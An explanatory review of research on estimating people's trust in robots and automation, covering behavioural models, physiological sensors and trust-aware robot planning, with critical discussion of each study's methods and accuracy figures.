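Accounting for the external cause prevents some false conclusions. If the drone has to switch to a new boundary and trust is steady, the formula predicts that the person will intervene whatever their level of trust. The intervention then provides almost no evidence about trust, so the belief hardly changes.

OPTIMo uses button presses as evidence of whether trust has just changed, and allows for mistakes because participants often pressed a button too hastily. It uses ratings as evidence of the level of trust, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1. It stores the probability of each trust level in a histogram with 300 bars. In each window, it spreads the probability out according to the rule for change, multiplies each bar by how probable the supervisor's actions were at that level of trust, and rescales the bars to add up to 1. Three seconds without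 an intervention also count as evidence, usually of higher or rising trust.

### How well did OPTIMo work?

Xu recruited 21 robotics researchers at a field robotics meeting. They had an average of four years' experience programming mobile robots, and only one was a woman. They supervised the drone in ten recorded sessions and could steer it with a gamepad at any time. The gamepad vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt them to report any change in trust, and they rated their trust after each session.

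Xu trained a separate model for each person on the first five sessions and tested it on the other five. The training procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the course of trust using the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to fit that course and the person's recorded actions. The table compares the model's average error in predicting trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, with that of Lee and Moray's equation.

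| Model | Average RMSE |
|---|---|
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | 0.16 |
| OPTIMo, one window of 150 seconds per session | 0.12 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to each person, using the robot's detected failures | 0.32 |
| The same, with an outside measure of performance added | 0.27 |
| The same with the outside measure, fitted to all participants together | 0.14 |

OPTIMo did much better than the equation when both were fitted to each person separately. This may be due as much to the difficulty of fitting the equation to only five ratings per person as to the value of watching behaviour. The equation fitted to everyone together had a smaller error than OPTIMo with three-second windows, but it used a measure of performance that a robot at work would not normally have.

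Predicted and reported trust were significantly correlated for only a third of the participants, but with five test ratings each, only a very strong correlation could reach significance. Simply adding up the button presses, as Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco had done, gave significant correlations for 38% of participants.

OPTIMo also used those button presses to predict the ratings. A press of "trust lost" is itself a report of trust, so the errors in the table do not show how well the model would predict the ratings from interventions alone. In ordinary use, few supervisors would keep reporting changes in their trust every ten seconds.

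### Drivers and the Kalman filter

A Kalman filter also alternates between prediction and correction, but it represents the belief as a normal distribution, so it needs to store only an average and a variance. The standard form assumes that trust changes by a linear rule, that behaviour depends linearly on trust, and that both include normally distributed noise.

As an invented example, suppose that the rule for change predicts a driver's trust to be 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Her behaviour alone would suggest 80, with a standard deviation of 20. The filter gives the behaviour a weight of

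10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2

The estimate therefore rises from 60 to 64, a fifth of the way to 80, and its standard deviation falls to about 8.9. If the driver's behaviour indicated her trust more precisely, the estimate would move further.

Jeevanandam and Jain describe a filter of this kind that Azevedo-Sa and colleagues developed in 2021 for conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Estimated trust changes when the car warns correctly of an obstacle, gives a false alarm or misses an obstacle. The filter then corrects the estimate using three signals: how much of the time the driver has the automation switched on, how much of the time they look at a secondary task, and how well they do that task. The reasoning is that drivers who trust the car can turn their attention to something else.

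In the experiment, 80 people in a driving simulator searched for a letter Q among Os on a side screen while the car drove itself. Each person made two drives with 12 obstacle events in each. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to 76 people and tested it on the other four. The typical error was under 10 points out of 100 for one of the four and under 20 for the other three. Four people are too few to establish the filter's accuracy, and an error approaching 20 points could make a wary driver look fairly trusting.

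The reference values were also partly constructed. Drivers completed a trust questionnaire only after each drive. During the drive, they reported after each event whether their trust had changed, using a five-option scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. The researchers counted each step as 3 points and worked backwards from the final questionnaire. If a driver's trust fell by 20 points after a single missed obstacle, the reference would have shown a drop of only 6.

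One of the four test drivers reported lower trust after a false alarm, but then used the automation more, looked at the search task more and scored better on it. The estimate of the driver's trust rose even though reported trust had fallen. The data cannot show whether the report or the behaviour was the better measure of trust.

### Motion and timing beside a robot arm

People who work next to a robot may seldom override it or receive advice from it, but their movements may still provide information about their trust. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), 14 people held a beaker while a robot arm poured the contents of another beaker into it. The researchers told them that the beakers contained hazardous chemicals, but they actually contained coarse salt.

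Each participant completed 16 pourings. An algorithm varied how long the arm took to reach the beaker (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body and how high it poured. After each pouring except the first, participants said whether it or their favourite so far promoted trust more, which gave 15 comparisons per person and 210 in total.

Motion sensors recorded how much participants faced the task, how far their heads moved, how closely the speed of their hands matched the robot's, and how long they took to start moving after the robot did. Two other indicators described the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. Campagna and colleagues calculated the difference in each indicator between the two motions being compared, then trained classifiers to predict which motion the person preferred. The best classifier, which combined three methods, was right 84.07% of the time.

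That figure probably overstates how well the method would do on new people. The researchers added 630 synthetic comparisons to the 210 real ones and labelled each synthetic one by a majority vote of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe this step before they describe splitting the data into training and test sets. If synthetic cases ended up in the test set, the classifiers were partly predicting labels that a simple rule had generated from the same real data. The paper also reports no test on participants left out of the training data.

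The labels are preferences between two motions, so they cannot show whether someone's trust was high or low. A participant might trust both motions completely and still prefer the faster one.

Reaction time and attention to the task influenced the predictions most, but the same signal could indicate opposite preferences in different people. A preference for the new motion went with more attention to the task in one participant and less in another. A model that applied the group's average pattern to everyone would therefore be systematically wrong about some people.

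### One behaviour, several causes

People also intervene because they are confident in their own skill, have time to spare, or because a mistake could do serious harm. A drone supervisor who trusts her detector may still check every alert when lives depend on it, and may accept alerts she doubts when she is busy.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a busy supervisor follows advice with probability 0.95 when her trust is high and 0.90 when it is low. Her compliance should then raise the probability of high trust only from 0.58 to 0.59. A machine that still used the old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would raise it to 0.76.

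Experiments can themselves give people reasons to act that are unrelated to trust. Xu's participants earned points at a tenth of the normal rate while steering, which gave them a reason to leave the drone alone whether or not they trusted it. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues paid bonuses for high scores on the letter search, so their drivers had a financial reason to look away from the road.

Trust can also change without any visible change in behaviour. Xu's participants flew each route twice. They intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings differed significantly. An estimator based on how often people intervened would not have detected the difference.

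One remedy is to model the other causes of reliance along with trust. Jeevanandam and Jain estimated trust, perceived risk and workload together in a driving simulator. Twenty people drove a route with construction zones and could switch the automation on or off. At some intersections they rated all three states from 0 to 100. For each driver, the researchers fitted a small decision tree that predicted reliance from the three states. One driver tended to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1. The states that predicted reliance differed from driver to driver.

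The method keeps a set of possible values for the states and assigns no probabilities within it. Each second, the set expands to include every value the driver could have reached since the last step. The method then removes values inconsistent with the driver's use of the automation and, when a rating arrives, with that rating. This avoids assuming a particular noise distribution, since a single driver provides little data for estimating one.

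For 11 drivers, the set was consistent with at least 75% of their later ratings, though each driver gave only a few. A larger set is also more likely to be consistent with the ratings. For two drivers, the sets were consistent with every later rating, but one covered on average 0.4% of the possible values and the other covered 38%, which narrows down the driver's state much less.

The estimates also helped predict whether drivers would be using the automation a minute later. The researchers measured how well the model predicted this by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen moment of automated driving higher than one of manual driving, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a method that assumed normally distributed noise and 0.68 for predictions that ignored everything the driver had done since training. However, a model can predict reliance well without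 separating trust from risk correctly, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice.

Three of the 20 drivers never switched between automated and manual driving during the training part of the route, so the researchers could not fit a decision tree for them. If someone always relies on a machine, or never does, researchers cannot tell from that behavior which changes in trust would matter. The experiment did not test how well the method would track trust after a mistake, because the automation never failed.

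### Separating trust from self-confidence

A car can detect a construction zone that makes driving harder, but it cannot directly observe how confident the driver feels. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) therefore treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either low or high. The belief is the set of probabilities assigned to the four possible combinations.

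Trust and self-confidence both affect whether the person relies on the machine, and each affects how the other changes. If reliance were the only evidence, it would be hard to tell which of the two hidden states was trust. The model therefore also uses the person's ratings of their own self-confidence, which it assumes depend on self-confidence alone.

An invented example shows how this helps. Suppose that people with high trust follow advice with probability 0.95 if their self-confidence is low and 0.60 if it is high, while people with low trust follow it with probability 0.50 and 0.30, respectively. Starting again from a probability of 0.58 for high trust, a refusal lowers it to 0.12 if the machine knows the person has low self-confidence, but only to 0.44 if it knows they have high self-confidence. A confident person's refusal is weaker evidence of distrust because their self-confidence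 is another likely explanation.

To fit the model, Williams and colleagues recruited people online to steer a penguin past six obstacles with a mouse. Before each of ten trials, participants chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which made the penguin more or less sensitive to the mouse. This setting changed after the fifth trial and could help or hinder, depending on the player's skill. After each trial, participants rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed data from 340 people after excluding 27 who seemed not to have tried to avoid the obstacles.

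When trust was low, people with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than those with high self-confidence. People who rated both trust and self-confidence highly also used it often. This second finding fits poorly with Lee and Moray's 1994 hypothesis that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. That hypothesis predicts no strong preference when both are high.

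The link between trust and reliance in these data may be partly due to how the researchers defined trust. They told participants it meant "assured reliance" on the character, ability, strength or truth of someone or something. A person who had just chosen to rely on the assistant might have given a high trust rating for that reason alone. After allowing for performance and self-confidence, trust ratings were almost 29 points higher when the assistant was on. People who left it off for a trial also learned nothing new from that trial about how well it worked.

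The model needs a lot of data because it has 152 parameters, most of them for how the two states change after different combinations of performance and assistance. The 340 participants made only ten choices each, so the researchers fitted a single model to all 3,400 choices, whereas Xu fitted one to each supervisor. A machine using the model must also measure the person's performance and repeatedly ask about their self-confidence instead of their trust. The model still leaves out workload and the consequences of a mistake.

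## Can brain, skin and eye signals reveal trust in real time?

A drone supervisor may watch her detector for a minute without pressing anything, which gives an estimator based on her actions little data. Sensors can still record signals from her brain, skin, heart and eyes then, without interrupting her. These signals may change when her trust changes, but they also change for other reasons.

### What the sensors record

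Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. Researchers usually divide the signal into frequency bands, from slow delta waves (about 1 to 4 cycles per second) to fast gamma waves (above 30), and calculate the power in each. Qin and colleagues chose EEG because it changes within milliseconds and is sensitive to attention, uncertainty and outcome monitoring, which plausibly accompany a change in trust. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) responds more slowly and uses light shone through the scalp to estimate blood oxygen levels in the outer parts of the brain. Active regions receive more oxygenated blood, so the signal might change when someone starts checking a machine they doubt.

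Sweating increases with arousal and makes skin conduct electricity better. Analysts separate the slowly changing level of conductance from quick responses to events, such as a machine's unexpected failure. An electrocardiogram measures heart rate and its variability. A worried user's heart may beat faster, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that heart measures may reflect stress or workload more than trust. It cites an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, questionnaires and behaviour agreed poorly.

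Gaze is more obviously connected to trust, because it shows how closely someone is monitoring the machine. Eye trackers record fixations (pauses on one spot), saccades (the jumps between them) and pupil size. The same paper describes an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people spent more time watching an automated parking system when they reported trusting it less.

### From signals to an estimate

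Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, show how researchers turn such signals into an estimate. They asked 48 adults to imagine driving a car with a sensor that reported either "obstacle detected" or "clear road". Participants chose whether to trust each report and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right for 20 trials and right only half the time for another 20, and some participants had the faulty trials first. The analysis had five steps:

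1. The researchers cut the EEG and skin-conductance recordings into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. They kept the windows between the sensor's report and the participant's answer, about 129 per person.
2. They calculated 149 features of each window, such as the average frequency at one electrode, the correlation between two electrodes and the size of the quick skin response.
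3. They selected the features that best separated trust from distrust, because a model with more features than examples can easily fit noise. Twelve features remained.
4. They trained a classifier for each person, which gave a probability of trust for each window.
5. They divided each person's windows at random into five parts and predicted each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

The classifiers averaged 71.22% accuracy for the 45 people with usable EEG. Always answering "distrust" would have been right roughly 56% of the time, judging from the reported results for each class. When the researchers selected features separately for each person, accuracy rose to 78.55%, ranging from 62% to 100%. However, they chose the features that best classified the same windows used for scoring, which tends to inflate accuracy.

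The researchers chose the common features using data from 33 of the participants. These features worked about as well for the other 12, which suggests the same features can be used for new people. The researchers still trained a new classifier for each of those 12, so they did not test whether one person's classifier works for another.

Hu, Akash and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Sensing of Trust in Human-Machine Interactions*, used the same kind of task with 31 people, 23 of whom had usable data. They selected ten features, one of which was response time, a behavioural measure. Average accuracy was 71.57% on the first 40 trials but 60.72% on all 100, because the sensor often switched between reliable and faulty in the last 60.

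In both studies, the researchers labelled all data from the reliable trials as trust and all data from the faulty trials as distrust, whatever the participant had chosen, rather than using reported trust as the correct answer. The behaviour of hundreds of people who did the task online matched these labels on average, but a participant who never realised that the sensor was faulty was still labelled as distrusting it.

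The design also made high accuracy easier to achieve. In the first 40 trials, each person's reliable trials came in one stretch and the faulty ones in another. Anything that drifted during the session, such as boredom or the contact between electrode and skin, would therefore help a classifier tell the two apart. Changing the order between participants doesn't solve this when each classifier learns from only one person. In the 2018 study, neighbouring windows also shared half their data, and the random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy was lower over 100 trials, which is consistent with drift having helped, although Hu and colleagues attribute it to trust never settling while the sensor kept switching between reliable and faulty.

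### Six kinds of sensor and 2,304 ratings

Rindfuss and colleagues replaced the two categories with a continuous estimate and compared it with people's own ratings. Their 12 participants worked with a simulated system that judged whether satellite data showed troop movements. They could open the evidence behind each judgement and disagree with it. They chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

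Participants used four versions of the system on four separate days. Each version was right either 67% or 84% of the time, and explained its confidence in either terse, robotic wording or natural language. The researchers varied reliability to change people's reasoned judgements of the system, and wording to change their feelings towards it. Each day, participants completed six six-minute trials and rated their trust every 45 seconds. The study collected 2,304 ratings in all.

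Participants wore sensors for EEG, fNIRS, skin conductance, heart activity, breathing and gaze. The sensor data, button presses and background questionnaires produced about 680 features for each 45-second window. The researchers adjusted the bodily measures for each person's resting values or average. They then used LASSO, a method that penalises large coefficients and drops features that add little. A linear regression predicted trust from the remaining features, about 320 on average.

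To test the model, they held out one randomly chosen trial from each person's six on each day, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated the process with ten different splits. They scored the predictions with Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their average)

Q² resembles R², the share of variance that a model explains, but uses data that the model was not fitted to. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average rating scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The average Q² was 0.64, with an RMSE of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. These two figures imply that always guessing the average would have given an RMSE of about 0.21. The model explained 83% of the variance in the training data, so part of that fit did not carry over to new trials.

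A model can have a high Q² without following changes in trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the variance in ratings comes from some people giving higher ratings than others. A model that predicted each person's average every time would have a Q² of 0.60. Rindfuss and colleagues' model could learn these averages because everyone in the test data was also in the training data, and age, race and personality scores can easily identify one person among 12.

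Each version of the system was also tested on its own day, and five of that day's six trials were in the training data. Anything peculiar to the day, such as the fit of the EEG cap, could therefore have helped the model predict how much the person trusted that version. The model probably captured some real changes in trust too, since its predictions generally rose and fell with the ratings in held-out trials. It was less accurate for people whose trust varied widely. In one split, the RMSE ranged from 0.07 for one participant to 0.21 for another.

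It is also unclear how much the bodily signals contributed. The other inputs included how often people agreed with the system, how long they spent examining its evidence and which wording the system used. Another input was people's rating, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system's recommendations. This is close to asking about trust, and a machine could not have the rating during the trial. Rindfuss and colleagues leave the question of how few sensors would be enough to future work. They also report that predictions got worse when all of a person's data was left out of training, so the score of 0.64 applies only to people the model already has data on.

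### Adding hidden dynamics to EEG

Rindfuss and colleagues' regression treats each window separately, although trust usually carries over from one moment to the next. In a version of the same satellite task, Qin and colleagues built this continuity into a model that uses only EEG. Ten people wore 62-electrode caps, and the power in six frequency bands at each electrode gave 372 features.

A small neural network reduces these features to two numbers. A Kalman filter then tracks a two-dimensional hidden state, and another small network converts the result into a trust rating. The networks can represent relationships that a linear model misses, such as a rise in one frequency band that matters only when another band is low.

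Participants completed four trials with each of four systems. For each person, the researchers held out one randomly chosen trial per system, trained the model on the other 12 trials, and repeated this 20 times. They compared the model with two simpler ones:

| Model | Average correlation with reported trust | Average RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, with hidden dynamics | 0.600 | 0.123 |
| Linear, with hidden dynamics | 0.489 | 0.128 |
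| Linear, without dynamics | 0.364 | 0.170 |

The new model's correlation was higher than the linear dynamic model's by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.17). The difference in error was less than 0.006 and not statistically significant (p = 0.297). Correlation can improve without much change in error because it does not depend on the overall level of the estimates. If someone reports trust of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, estimates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 correlate perfectly but are always 0.2 too high. A machine that shows more evidence whenever estimated trust falls below 0.5 would not do so for this person, even when they report 0.4.

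The published scores also don't measure how well the model would work live. Qin and colleagues used smoothing, which revises the estimate for each moment using EEG from later in the trial. They note that the model can run on past data alone, as a live system must, but this would probably make it less accurate. For the linear dynamic model, they mention a Kalman filter but no smoothing. If they didn't smooth its estimates, part of the new model's advantage may come from having later data. Each system was used on a different day, as in Rindfuss and colleagues' study, so differences between days could have helped all three models.

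### Using gaze to detect overtrust and undertrust

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect whether trust was too high or too low. They cite Lu and Sarter, who had proposed inferring trust in real time from measures such as how long people fixate and how far their eyes travel. Lu and Sarter later compared several machine-learning methods for this, with models for individuals and for groups.

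In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ten people watched moving targets on a map and accepted or rejected an automated agent's alarms. They did 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels, nominally 50, 70, 80 and 90%, and knew the level in advance. They completed a trust questionnaire after every six tasks, and the researchers used Guo and Yang's Beta model to estimate trust between questionnaires. The researchers classed trust, on a scale of 100, as undertrust if it was more than 5% below the agent's percentage reliability and as overtrust if it was more than 5% above.

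The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify these states from gaze. It detected 88% of undertrust cases but only 51% of overtrust cases, and classified almost all the other overtrust cases as calibrated. Missing half of the overtrust cases is a serious weakness, because designers probably most want to detect operators who accept a poor system's alarms too readily.

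The labels depend on the agent's reliability as well as the person's trust. Someone whose trust is always 75 counts as undertrusting an agent that is 90% reliable and overtrusting one that is 70% reliable. If people look around more when they know an agent is unreliable, their gaze could predict these labels without containing any information about trust.

A second model estimated the level of trust in the cases that the first had classified as calibrated, and explained 90% of the variance. But reliability was one of the second model's inputs, and trust labelled as calibrated is within 5% of reliability by definition, so the high score is weak evidence that gaze improved the estimates.

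### Trust, workload or surprise?

The main objection to all these methods is that the signals may reflect something else that changes along with trust. A machine's failure can surprise people, add to their work and lower their trust at once. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* reports that failures increased operators' workload and reduced their trust. An experiment that changes only the machine's reliability therefore cannot show whether a sensor is detecting trust or workload.

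The features that the models use may reflect mental states other than trust. Akash and colleagues based their classifiers partly on activity in central brain regions, and acknowledge that earlier studies had linked this activity to anxiety and mental workload. Qin and colleagues' model relied heavily on slow activity towards the front of the head, in frequency bands that other researchers associate with attention, workload and emotion.

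Studies that vary workload are a better test. Akash and colleagues cite an experiment by Khawaji and colleagues in which people communicated by text chat. Both trust and mental load affected skin conductance, so a change in conductance alone could not show which had changed.

The evidence on gaze is more troubling. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people did a tracking task while automation helped them with a monitoring task. When tracking became harder, people looked at the monitoring task less often and reported less trust in the automation. An estimator based on the assumption that people look less at machines they trust would have shown trust rising. One explanation is that people who paid less attention to the automation perceived its behaviour less accurately.

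*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes an experiment relevant to surprise. Its 24 participants watched a simulated machine-learning algorithm identify letters, but did not have to decide whether to rely on it. The algorithm was right 90% of the time in some blocks of trials and 60% in others. The researchers averaged the EEG that followed its errors and compared it with the average after correct answers. Averaging cancels out much of the unrelated brain activity.

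Between 500 and 700 milliseconds after an answer, a positive signal at the back of the head was larger for errors than for correct answers. The difference was greater when errors were rare. The researchers compare the signal to well-known brain responses to rare or unexpected events, which suggests that it reflects surprise. However, participants also trusted the algorithm more when it was 90% reliable, so comparing reliability levels cannot separate the effects of surprise and trust.

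Comparing people within a block comes closer to separating trust from error frequency, because everyone saw errors equally often. If the brain responses measured trust, they should have differed between people who trusted the algorithm more and those who trusted it less. Of 12 correlations between trust and brain responses (three responses in each of four blocks), only one was significant (r = −0.49). In that block, people with smaller responses to errors reported more trust. An earlier study by de Visser and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different brain response, which was larger in people who reported more trust. With only 24 participants, the 2026 study may have missed moderate correlations, but its results give little reason to treat any of these responses as a measure of trust.

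A stronger test would vary workload and reliability independently. Researchers could train an estimator on drone supervisors while steering is easy, then test it while steering is hard, with both reliable and unreliable detectors. If the estimate fell when steering became harder but the supervisors' trust ratings did not, the estimator would be responding to workload. A signal that reflects both trust and workload could still be useful if the machine had separate information about workload. The drone software, for example, could record how hard the steering is and account for it, much as OPTIMo accounts for external causes of an intervention.

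### Delay, calibration and comfort

A car that asks its driver to take over may need an estimate of trust within seconds. The averaged brain responses in the letter experiment require many repetitions of a known event, so they are impractical here. Heart measures in the golf-cart experiment covered the 20 seconds after an incident, and Rindfuss and colleagues' features cover 45 seconds. Akash and colleagues used one-second windows but smoothed the output across 15 of them, or nearly five trials.

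Fitting a model to each person also takes time. To train Akash and colleagues' classifiers, a new user would have to complete 20 trials with a sensor that was wrong half the time. Qin and colleagues' models used 12 trials of about 11 minutes from each person, or more than two hours of EEG with a trust rating every 30 seconds. An organisation might accept this for pilots or satellite operators, but someone who has just bought a car probably wouldn't. The test trials came from the same days as the training trials, so the results don't show whether a model would still work when the user put the cap on again another day.

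The sensors are also a burden to wear. Akash and colleagues cleaned participants' skin with alcohol, applied conductive cream and asked them to keep one hand still on the desk. In the 2016 study, the researchers lost the data of eight of their 31 participants because of problems with the EEG. Rindfuss and colleagues needed two trained staff to fit their sensors. They consider it unrealistic for operators to wear all of them at work, but suggest that one or two might be enough for a real-time model. Eye trackers like the one Wang and colleagues used need no electrodes or gel, but that team still lost the data of two of its 12 participants because of interruptions and tracker faults.

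## How can a robot use a trust estimate when it plans its actions?

A robot arm is clearing a table while a person watches and can take over at any moment. The arm can carry the wine glass safely, but the person doubts it and takes the glass first. With an estimate of the person's trust, the robot could start with something unbreakable and leave the glass until later. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) built a robot that plans this way, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

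### What is a POMDP?

A POMDP has six main parts:

- states, which describe the whole situation (here, which objects are still on the table and how much the person trusts the robot);
- actions, such as reaching for a particular object;
- transition probabilities, which describe how each action is likely to change the state;
- observations, such as whether the person intervenes;
- observation probabilities, which describe how likely each observation is in each state;
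- rewards, which score each outcome.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the robot cannot observe all of the state. The robot can see the objects but not the trust, so it keeps a belief about trust and updates it after each action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every combination of visible objects and belief. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward, which a planner can calculate from the value of each belief:

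value of a belief = the highest, over all actions, of (expected reward now + 0.99 × expected value of the next belief)

The number 0.99 is a discount factor, which makes a reward count for 1% less with each step of delay.

Because of the second term, the action with the best immediate reward may not be the best choice. An action can change the person's trust, which affects how they respond to later actions. Their response can also reveal how much they trust the robot, and this more accurate belief can help the robot choose better actions later.

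### The trust-POMDP

Chen and colleagues' table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves. The rewards were:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person lets the robot continue, and it succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person lets the robot continue, and it fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
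| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model represents trust as a whole number from 1 to 7. After each object, new trust follows a normal distribution with

expected trust = a × previous trust + b

The values of a, b and the standard deviation depend on the object and on what happened to it. In the fitted model, successes raised trust, failures lowered it, and interventions left it unchanged or slightly lower.

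A second rule links trust to interventions in two steps. S is the logistic function, which also appears in OPTIMo:

expected chance of success = S(g × trust + h)

probability of letting the robot continue = S(chance of success × reward for success + chance of failure × reward for failure)

The chances of success and failure are those the person expects, and g and h differ between objects. For the glass, the number inside the second S runs from −9 for someone certain the robot will fail to 3 for someone certain it will succeed. The probability of letting it continue therefore runs from almost 0 to 0.95. For a bottle, it runs only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will take at least 27% of the bottles themselves, however much they trust the robot. An extra parameter for how strongly people respond to differences in reward would remove this odd limit.

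To fit both rules, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to intervene, and saw the result. They answered four questions about trust at the start and after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another.

### Bottle or glass first?

Suppose that one bottle and one glass remain, and that the person's trust is only 3. The robot will succeed with either object if the person lets it, but the person doesn't know that. With invented numbers, the person gives the robot a 60% chance with the glass and an 80% chance with the bottle. They let it continue with probability

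S(0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9) = S(−1.8) ≈ 0.14 for the glass

S(0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.69 for the bottle

If the robot reaches for the glass first, it can expect 3 × 0.14 = 0.43 points from it. If we assume for simplicity that the probability for the bottle stays at 0.69, the total is about 1.12.

If it starts with the bottle, it can expect 0.69 points at once. A success also raises the person's trust to 4, where they give the robot a 70% chance with the glass and let it continue with probability S(−0.6) ≈ 0.35. If they took the bottle themselves, the probability for the glass stays at 0.14. The robot can then expect

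3 × (0.69 × 0.35 + 0.31 × 0.14) ≈ 0.87 points

from the glass, for a total of about 1.56 (ignoring the discount). Starting with the bottle is better because its success makes the person more likely to allow the attempt on the glass.

The can helps the robot find out how much the person trusts it. Suppose the robot's belief gives equal probability to a distrustful person, who expects it to succeed with the can 60% of the time, and a trusting one, who expects 90%. By the same formula, the distrustful person lets the robot continue with probability 0.40 and the trusting person with probability 0.80. If the person lets it continue, the probability that they are trusting rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The robot would learn much less from a bottle, because even a distrustful person usually leaves it to the robot, and it would risk a much larger penalty with the glass.

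In a simulation where the robot was 90% likely to drop the glass, Chen and colleagues' planner started with the can when it could choose to fail on purpose. Without that option, it started with the glass, because trust was lowest at the beginning and the person was therefore most likely to step in and save the glass.

### How well did it work with people?

Chen and colleagues compared their policy with one based on a trust-free model, in which the probability that a person will intervene on each object never changes. The trust-free policy took the glass first, then the can and the bottles. The trust-based policy began with the bottles and left the glass until last. To simplify the comparison, the researchers made the robot succeed at every attempt. Participants still rated their trust, but the robot did not use the ratings.

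| | Online videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Advantage in total reward, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Both differences in reward were statistically significant (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 with the real robot). The real-robot percentages come from very few decisions, because each group had ten people and each person faced one glass. A 71% reduction therefore corresponds to a fall from seven interventions to two.

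The trust-based policy worked by having the robot reach for the glass after trust had risen, not by making people more trusting overall. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the two groups. Trust rose in both as the robot kept succeeding, but under the other policy the robot reached for the glass before that rise. They also report that early successes raised trust more than later ones, so an early success with the glass may have made up for the extra interventions in the trust-free group.

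The trust-free policy was also easy to beat. It assumed that the probability of an intervention never changes, so every order of objects had the same expected reward, apart from the discount of 1% per step. It therefore put the glass first for a tiny expected gain, which was a bad order for people with little initial trust. A fixed rule of moving the least fragile objects first would probably have matched much of the trust-based policy's performance. No group used such a rule, so the experiments cannot show whether estimating trust during the task helped.

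After adjusting for their different numbers of parameters, the trust-based and trust-free models of behaviour are almost tied. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed choices more probable, was −153.37 for the trust-based model and −156.40 for the trust-free model. But the trust-based model has two parameters for each object instead of one, or three extra in total. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common way to compare models, the log-likelihood must rise by one unit per extra parameter to justify adding them, so it needed to rise by 3 and rose by 3.03. People did intervene less often as their reported trust rose, especially for the glass, but the object alone already explained much of what they did.

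Chen and colleagues later refitted the trust update to the real-robot data, with separate values for the first two steps and the last three. Under the new policy, the robot moved the can second instead of fourth, to gain more trust from an early success. The number of states is 4 to the power of the number of objects, so the planning method they used could handle only roughly nine objects. Larger tasks would need a planner that searches ahead only from the current belief, instead of working out an action for every possible belief in advance.

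### Asking a supervisor for help

A robot that expects an interruption can also offer the person control. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated mobile robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask its supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. The supervisor could also interrupt the robot's attempt. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed.

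The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts on easy objects but 75% on hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the direct path. The researchers fitted a model in which trust was either high or low to the choices of 33 people, who completed 71 trials each. On hard objects, supervisors let the robot continue with probability 0.94 when their trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. On easy objects, they almost always let it continue.

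The resulting POMDP policy never asks for help with an easy object. With a hard one, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. This threshold follows almost entirely from the rewards in the current trial. An uninterrupted attempt on a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth 1.175 points if trust is high and 0.538 if it is low, while asking is always worth 1. The two choices are equal when the probability of high trust is

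(1 − 0.538) ÷ (1.175 − 0.538) ≈ 0.73

Planning for later trials therefore made little difference to the decision.

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with hard objects can also repair trust, perhaps because it makes the robot seem cautious. Their evidence is weak. In their model, the probability that low trust becomes high is 0.13 after a request, with an estimated error of 0.17, and 0.12 after a failed attempt on a hard object. It is much higher, 0.64, after a success on a hard object.

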